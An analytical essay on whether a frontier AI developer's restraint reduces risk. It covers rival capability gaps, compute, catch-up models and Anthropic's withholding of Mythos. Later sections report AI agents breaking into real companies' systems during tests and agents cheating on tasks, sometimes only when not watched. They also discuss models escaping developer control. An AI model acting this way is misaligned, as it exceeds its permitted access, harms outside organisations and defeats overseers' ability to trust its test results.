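All these lags measure the time between public releases. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it only internally until releasing it in April, and a rival releases an equally good one in August. An index would show a four-month lag, but the first company was the only one with that capability for seven months.

The leading closed developers hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Their reasons may be safety, cost or competition. Epoch AI can include a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, so its figures may leave out withheld models. AISI also notes that Claude Mythos 5, the closed model in its latest comparison, is not Anthropic's most capable. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would make the gap smaller, but Epoch expects its figures to understate the gap overall.

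Nobody outside the companies knows how large the gaps between developers are. This makes it harder to argue that a developer's rivals were close behind it, because the developer holds part of the evidence.

### The leading closed models

The top closed models are much closer to each other. On 23 October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the general index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, it reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

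The lag between Anthropic and OpenAI, then, was days or weeks. Gemini 4 Argon had fallen from near the top to eight points behind, although its own performance had not declined. Developers release models at different times, so a ranking on any one day partly reflects who released one most recently.

Models with equal scores can still perform differently on real work. Epoch AI's staff graded models by hand on tasks from their own work, against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

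The choice of scale can also make a gap between developers seem to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, assuming that both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. It proves that on any score with a ceiling, the two eventually get practically the same result, because both approach 100% and the richer developer only gets there sooner. On a scale without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, the gap can last forever.

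Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a benchmark of single steps, they are less than one point apart. But if a job has 100 steps and all must succeed, the first model finishes it about 37% of the time and the second about 90%. A narrowing gap in percentage scores is therefore weak evidence that two developers' models could cause the same damage, particularly in a long attack.

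### How much of the frontier is computing power

Developers might end up close together because they share techniques, or because they all keep buying more chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and a figure for training compute, the number of calculations that went into training the model. They then fitted this equation:

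ln( y / (1 − y) ) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute. The left-hand side, known as the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₀ is a constant, and β is the benefit of more compute. δ depends only on the period in which the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers shared. ν, the "secret sauce" of the title, depends only on the developer and captures whatever lets one company get more out of the same compute, such as better data or unpublished methods. ε is the remainder, which is specific to the individual model.

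The estimate for β was 0.79, which means that ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ was 0.69. Multiplying compute by 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79, or about 7.5, would have raised the score by the same amount. So a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match an otherwise similar model from the last period.

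Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, and 47% was specific to individual models. Company-specific technique accounted for most of the rest. Shared progress explained only a few percent, partly because the method measures differences between models, and progress that reaches everyone at once does little to create them.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which is where their summary figure of 80% to 90% comes from. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama and scored 85% to Llama's 30%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. In their equation, the extra compute adds 2.9, which alone would have been more than enough to produce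 the whole gain. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference between the companies adds 0.3. The remaining term subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would suggest, even for an OpenAI model.

Below the frontier, technique accounted for most of the improvement. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 over the period, with shared progress and company-specific technique contributing about equally. A developer can therefore rely on better methods to reach last year's level, but has to pay for more compute to lead.

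These results have some large uncertainties. The frontier figures compare only two models and rely on an outside estimate of the compute used for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI does not disclose. Compute still dominated when the analysis was repeated without such estimates. The company effects are much less certain. The estimate for OpenAI is equivalent to getting about ten times as much out of its compute as a small developer does, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to almost 80 times, so OpenAI could have an extremely valuable secret or hardly any secret at all.

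The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because there were no good figures for the compute they use at inference. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, compute was still the largest factor in progress at the frontier, but it mattered less. Reasoning models have since become standard, so the estimate of 80% to 90% may well be too high for the frontier of late 2026.

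### Two published ideas

Shared techniques may have helped every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which techniques made algorithms more efficient from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain over that period at 22,000 times, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with one 22,000th of the compute.

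One study removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same level of performance. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some of the improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for what the study had not tested, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

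Most of the missing gains appeared only as the models grew. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated an advantage of about 350-fold.

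The other big gain came from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had advised developers with more compute to put most of it into a larger model. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper showed that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. That change gave a gain of a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and all the other improvements together gave 2.6. Multiplying the three factors gives a total of nearly 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, where gains that multiply can be added, the two big ideas account for 88% of the total.

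The factor of 350 is an uncertain extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and a small error in the trend becomes large when the trend is extended that far. The study also leaves out improvements in training data and everything after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

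Still, the findings support one part of the five-step argument quite well. Any developer could read the papers that contained the decade's most valuable techniques, but those techniques were worth far more to a company with a huge budget than to one with a small budget. A small laboratory got perhaps an eightfold gain from the Transformer paper, and only developers that later spent at the frontier level got the gain of several hundredfold.

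### Catching up without becoming alike

Developers also watch each other's results and can see where they are losing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies LM Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer in head-to-head comparisons. The paper uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

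The field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leading model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader more than doubled.

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For each additional ten points that a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points there. This pattern held for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test. A low rating can be partly bad luck, which would make the next one look like an improvement, but a test for this indicated that noise alone did not explain the result.

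Even so, the models did not all acquire the same strengths. Google's and Meta's were relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's formed a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. This shows that general scores can converge while particular abilities still differ. However, these differences are in what people like about chatbots, and two models with different styles may be equally good at hacking.

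The paper also has a mathematical model of the competition, in which each developer divides its investment among several skills to win as many comparisons as it can. Developers with similar methods tend to end up with similar models, but similar models can also come from very different methods. Raman and colleagues constructed a case in which two developers use very different methods and invest in different skills, yet their models have almost exactly the same balance of skills because the contest rewards that balance.

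We can't infer from two similar models that their developers used the same techniques, let alone that one got them from the other. The companies may have been trying to build the same capabilities. For example, every leading developer sells to programmers, so each has a reason to make its models better at coding.

### Each company's decision to scale

Until at least early 2025, most of the performance of frontier models came from compute, which a company has only if its managers decide to pay for chips and use them for a larger model. When OpenAI and Anthropic reach the same level within weeks of each other, it is partly because both decided to spend enough to get there.

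A follower like Moonshot can say more plausibly than a leading developer that its capabilities came from others, but it still has to train its model and choose to release it. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. At the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured, shared progress would have cut the compute Moonshot needed by less than half in that time. Something else, possibly distillation, must have made up the difference.

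Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. A frontier developer might argue that anyone with the same chips would have built the same model. That could be true, but only a handful of companies have that much compute, and each made its own decision to build at that scale. Some may have made that decision mainly because they saw the others doing the same, in which case each company's spending was partly a cause of its rivals' spending.

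## What changes when one developer holds back

Whether a leading developer's restraint prevents anything depends on how much its rivals learn from it. Rivals that learn a good deal from the leader will slow down when it stops, because it no longer produces anything new to learn from, while those that work everything out for themselves will continue at the same speed.

### A follower that learns from the leader

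Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a simple model. Gan, an economist, wrote it about two rival countries, but the algebra is the same for two companies. The follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here G is the capability gap between the leader and the follower, and a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research. δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead and slows as the gap closes, because the follower has less left to learn.

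Suppose the leader halts. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, and adding up the time until it reaches zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

G is now the gap on the day of the halt, ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research. The raw lead is the time the follower would need if it kept up the speed it had on that day:

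raw lead = G / (a + δG)

If a leader is six points ahead on a capability index and both developers gain one point a month, the raw lead is six months. If 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, a is 0.2, δ is about 0.133 and u is 4. When the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months. Six months into the halt, the follower has closed two-thirds of the gap, but its speed has fallen by more than half.

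If diffusion supplies only 20% of the follower's progress, a is 0.8, δ is about 0.033 and u is 0.25. This follower catches up after about 6.7 months, so the halt has delayed it by only three weeks.

The more a follower depends on the leader, the more the leader's restraint slows the follower. This is a problem for the five-step argument, which starts from the premise that developers share techniques. If they share them because followers copy the leader, the leader would make a large difference by halting.

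Gan inferred the 80% from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, rather than measuring it. The group had suggested that the follower was four to eight months behind and would need roughly 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. A raw lead of six months implies that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, while a lead of four months implies 94% and a lead of eight months implies 58%. Because Gan used the 12 months to calculate the 80%, the 12 months cannot serve as evidence for it. The unsettled disagreement over how much Chinese companies gain from distillation is, in effect, a disagreement about part of u.

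A leader can slow a dependent follower without stopping completely. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. A leader whose follower gets 80% of its progress from diffusion could therefore cut its speed to a fifth and stay in front, although its lead would shrink to almost nothing.

A company can also continue its research but keep the results private, which reduces δ. In a fuller version of the model, where progress speeds up over time, Gan found that halving δ lengthened the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthened it to 13.5 months.

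### When rivals are already level

All of this requires one developer to be clearly ahead. If two developers are level, G is zero, so there is no gap for either to learn from, and halting one still leaves the other as a source of the same capability. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently been days or weeks apart, so this limit applies to them.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three evenly matched companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When they race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If one company cuts its share to 0.06%, practically a halt, its rivals reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three companies to 0.06% would lower it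 to 6%, so one company acting alone achieves about 27% of that reduction.

That effect is substantial, but it follows mostly from Gan's assumption that each company contributes a third of the danger when all three move at the same pace. Even if the two rivals didn't slow at all, the same formula would give a risk of about 61%, because one source of danger would be almost gone.

This assumption suits accidents, such as a company losing control of its own model, but not misuse by a criminal who needs just one good hacking model and can get it from any of three suppliers. If one supplier holds back, the criminal can still use either of the other two, so holding back may prevent very little. The claim that restraint is futile is therefore much stronger for misuse of an easily available model than for accidents inside a company.

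When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. Gan finds that when one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the ratio is exactly three, and the rivals do not respond to a small change. Nobody knows the true ratio for the AI industry.

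A pause can also be in the leader's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose AI systems become dangerous when capability gets too far ahead of safety research. In one pattern, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is high, neither firm can gain by departing from this pattern, and it is no longer stable for both to race. When the danger is intermediate, this pattern and racing by both firms are each stable, so the outcome could depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

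### When a slower leader makes things worse

Some developers say that if they slowed down, less careful companies would take over. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives this claim some support. Gan simulates a follower that keeps racing and learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The simulation runs from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe in that period, split by whose models cause it. Some totals differ from the sum by a point because of rounding.

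| What the leader does | From the leader's models | From the follower's models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
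| Uses older models to do its research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% |

The risk ceiling would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% if there were no follower, but with the follower racing, it raises the total chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly towards the end, when the models are most capable. The less careful follower then catches up and runs equally powerful models, which adds risk even if it never passes the leader.

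A leader that slows down too much loses its lead. If it put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months. Slowing down can also raise total risk even if the leader stays ahead. With the leader's safety effort held at its usual level, total risk is 57% when it puts 2.5% of its computing power into capability research, and 72% when it puts in 0.85%, roughly the lowest share that keeps it in front.

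The worry about careless rivals is therefore reasonable, but it is an argument against slowing down at the wrong time or wasting the time gained. In the same simulation, an early pause spent on safety research greatly lowers the risk. That result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

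### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview and would not put it on general sale. Anthropic said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept developing models, so the case can show only what happens when a developer withholds a finished model from general sale.

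Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who could use the model. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic's competitor Google, got access to defend their own systems, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

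Anthropic's Mythos model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model.

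Defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. By 2 June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many partners also used the model to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. But people could not verify, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them, so presumably far fewer than 10,000 had been fixed.

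The benefit was also uneven. The Schneier on Security essay objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that 50 companies could not replace specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

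The announcement also prompted others to prepare. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that senior US financial officials met the heads of major banks within days to discuss the model. Security teams had been preparing for AI-assisted attacks since April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

OpenAI was not far behind. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work, which the company offered to vetted defenders on 14 April. About nine days later it released a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to everyone. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the ordinary version refuses to write working attacks, while approved defenders get a version that refuses less. On 7 May OpenAI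 gave a small group an even more permissive version.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on simulated networks and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On a 32-step attack, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos also completed a second network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts. Mythos was probably better at hacking, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was much smaller than its lead over earlier models. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) called the two comparable and noted that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

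Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It sent requests about hacking and other high-risk subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The same day, it gave its vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

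A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release such abilities to everyone, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Both statements can be true, because blocking most security work is easier than telling defenders from attackers. But Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release, so it had commercial reasons to stop waiting.

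Three days after the release, Anthropic disabled both new models to comply with a US government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the government ordered the suspension, it is not evidence about voluntary restraint. In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three access levels that let security professionals apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

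### What the delay bought

The delay did little to postpone public access to a comparable model. GPT-5.5 came out about 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, so anyone could buy access to a model with roughly similar underlying ability for nearly seven of the nine weeks before Fable 5. Many of Anthropic's partners had a head start of more than 16 days, because they had already been using Mythos for several weeks by 7 April.

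This measure leaves out the safeguards, though. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had blocked it from cybersecurity tasks. Attackers who wanted a model with similar skill and no dependable safeguards had to wait for one with open weights. By the end of September, nearly six months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 was at that level.

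Anthropic could not have secured those six months alone. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have secured only two or three weeks. Likewise, OpenAI's refusals would have protected few people if Mythos had been on open sale. Each company's caution was valuable largely because the other was cautious too, so assessing one company's contribution while taking the other's for granted is misleading.

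Some security researchers doubt that there was much to withhold. Schneier on Security's essay reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. The later post on the same site cites an analysis in which another small model did just as well when the user gave it more guidance. If ordinary models could do most of this work, withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic suggested.

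That evidence has limits. Anyone repeating a published result already knows that there is a flaw to find, which makes the search much easier. Reproducing selected examples also doesn't show that a small model could find thousands of new flaws or match the 181 attacks on Firefox. On the other hand, Anthropic chose the examples it published, and in April outsiders didn't know how often Mythos reported flaws that were not there. Some observers saw the emphasis on danger as marketing, according to *Behold Mythos!*

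Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented. We would need to know which of the 10,000 flaws defenders fixed in time, which ones attackers would have found, how many would have been revealed anyway by GPT-5.5 or an older model, and when OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 working internally. The delay seems to have given defenders a real but short head start, and the restrictions on hacking, which lasted much longer, probably mattered more.

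### How a first release speeds up rivals

The first developer to reach a capability can also help its rivals reach it sooner, as OpenAI probably did with o1. Mythos Preview could have had the same effect, because Anthropic published the model's test scores and described some of the attacks.

However, it can hardly explain GPT-5.5, because training a frontier model takes far longer than 16 days. OpenAI had also written on 14 April that it was preparing for more capable models over the next few months. ARI adds that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, the hacking ability came from general improvement rather than special training. Other companies pursuing the same improvement were therefore presumably on a similar path.

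AISI's results also suggest that two companies separately made similar advances in AI hacking ability at about the same time. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both went well beyond that trend, within weeks of each other.

An announcement is more likely to help developers behind the frontier. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable after the Mythos announcement, but the timing does not prove that the announcement caused the attempt, and Zhipu may have wanted those skills already.

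Evidence of competitive pressure is also ambiguous. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) said that OpenAI had "answered" Anthropic within a week, while OpenAI described the launch as an extension of a programme it had started in February. Both accounts could be right, since a company can prepare a product for months and then choose its launch date with a competitor in mind.

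Gan's model of competing companies suggests how large the effect of competitive pressure could be. With two companies, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the dangerous period lasts almost 28 months. With three, each puts in 50%, and the period lasts 18 months. Gan set the strength of the competition so that three companies would reach exactly 50%, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it. If being early mattered half as much for winning the prize, the three companies would put only 8% into research.

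Publishing research could, in theory, slow the race. If every company published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But real companies publish late and keep their most valuable methods private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who read what these companies publish.

If Anthropic had announced nothing, it might still have let 50 organisations use the model under a promise of secrecy, but banks and security teams outside that group would have had no warning. The secret might not have lasted either, since Fortune had reported the model's existence in March after a data leak.

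## Whether equal capability means equal risk

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply for it. If Anthropic sold Mythos to the public, its models would be no more capable than before, but the risk would be greater.

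The five-step argument holds only if equal capability produces equal harm. But the harm we should expect from a developer depends both on how often things go wrong and on how much damage each failure does, which engineers call its "blast radius". Equally capable models may well have the same blast radius. Two equally skilled hacking models loose in the same hospital network, for example, could probably do about the same damage. But a developer has a good deal of control over how often things go wrong.

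### What the harm depends on

The risk from a model depends on at least six things. The model's capability limits what a user, or the model itself, could do. The number of users matters, and so does who they are, because a thousand vetted security engineers probably include fewer criminals than a thousand anonymous customers. Safeguards affect how many of those criminals get help. The security of the weights matters because a thief could run a copy without those safeguards. Finally, models sometimes do damage that no user asked for, and some do so more often than others.

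These combine into three sources of harm:

misuse = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share whose attack then works × damage per attack

misbehaviour = tasks run × share that go badly wrong × damage per incident

theft = chance that someone steals the weights × damage done with the stolen copy

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, A and B. All the figures below are invented and cover one year.

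| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to use it for an attack | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those whose attack works | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected harm from misuse** | **$5 million** | **$40 million** |
| Tasks run | 100 million | 100 million |
| Tasks that go badly wrong | 1 in a million | 15 in a million |
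| Damage per incident | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Expected harm from misbehaviour** | **$2 million** | **$30 million** |
| Chance that someone steals the weights | 1% | 10% |
| Damage done with the stolen copy | $300 million | $300 million |
| **Expected harm from theft** | **$3 million** | **$30 million** |
| **Total** | **$10 million** | **$100 million** |

The two models can do the same things and cause the same damage when something fails, but B's expected harm is ten times A's. If only B's safeguards improved to match A's, its expected harm from misuse would fall to $10 million, but its total expected harm would fall only to $70 million.

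As models improve, it matters more whether their developers are careful or careless. If every damage figure in the table doubled, B would still be ten times as dangerous as A, but the gap between them would grow from $90 million to $180 million.

The example also supports part of the argument. A causes only $10 million of the $110 million in total harm, so about 91% of the harm would remain if A's developer shut down. Regulators therefore have good reason to look at B first. But the remaining harm doesn't make the two developers equally dangerous, and it doesn't excuse B's developer.

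### Four companies with the same kind of accident

The best evidence that developers pose similar risks comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs during a test that July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

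Meta and Google had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that Meta's model had entered a real company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported Google's case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

When four leading developers have similar accidents within a few months, it's hard to blame one unusually careless company. All four train models in similar ways to complete difficult tasks, and test hacking skills by giving a model something to hack. A fifth company with equally capable models and similar tests should probably expect a similar accident.

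We can't tell which company is safest from the number of incidents alone. A company with four break-ins in ten thousand tests may be more careful than one with a single break-in in a hundred, and a company that keeps poor records may never find its own break-ins. We would also need to know how many tests each company ran and how closely it checked them.

The accidents also had causes unrelated, or nearly so, to capability. In Anthropic's case, someone had misconfigured a network, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools. If the monitoring works, OpenAI now poses less risk even though its models are more capable.

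Even if all four companies were equally dangerous, that would do little to support the five-step argument, because each company adds its own risk of an accident. Nobody has suggested that a Google model would have broken into Hugging Face in July if OpenAI's had not. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second such model could double the probability of an escape. If four developers each had an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one escape would be about 3.9%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies.

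### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in December by the security startup Gray Swan, publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, but those two models may not be equally capable. A fairer comparison is between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Fable cheated about five times as often. One of Google's two models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so we can't infer much from the company's name either. A developer has to measure each model and decide whether it behaves well enough to release.

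Faking a test result might waste a few hours of someone's time, which is far less serious than a catastrophe, and we can't assume that a model that cheats five times as often is five times as likely to do something terrible. Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample, and a model might cheat less because it has noticed it is being tested. Still, cheating has some bearing on serious accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were trying to raise their score on a test.

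Differences in misuse risk between developers' models probably come more from who can access the models than from how they behave. Britain's AI Security Institute found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners, while Moonshot published Kimi's weights, so a criminal would find it much easier to get help from Kimi.

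Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has rejected the premise that equal capability means equal risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on "the people who build it" and the societies that govern it, citing safeguards against misuse, care in training, and willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that a careful company makes a difference, but the evidence from behaviour and access supports him. His view also makes his company answerable for those choices.

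### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues identified six companies that had nevertheless built a version of the premise into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Version | How other developers' models could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
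| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might lower the security of the weights if public models were about as capable and less secure |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the feared event would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
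| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of a justification. Anthropic wrote that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI wrote that a less careful rival could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

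This argument has some merit. If anyone can download a model that answers a dangerous question, another company that refuses to answer it annoys legitimate researchers and may protect very few people. Safeguards can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A company that takes on this overhead while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage.

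Meta's definition made a model's risk depend the most on what other models could do. A model reached the critical threshold only if the feared event "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a competitor both used that test, and each trained a model good enough to help someone cause the same catastrophe. Neither model would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one. Both would therefore face a weaker rule than either would if it were the only such model.

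Other industries also compare risks, but usually against a more demanding baseline. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under this principle, a train maker cannot justify its brakes just by showing that a competitor's are worse.

### What a company would have to show

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to relax its safeguards for this reason has to show that the other model has the dangerous capability, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

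AI companies struggle to judge the capabilities of their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's model is even harder, because a company may have to rely on the competitor's published scores, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

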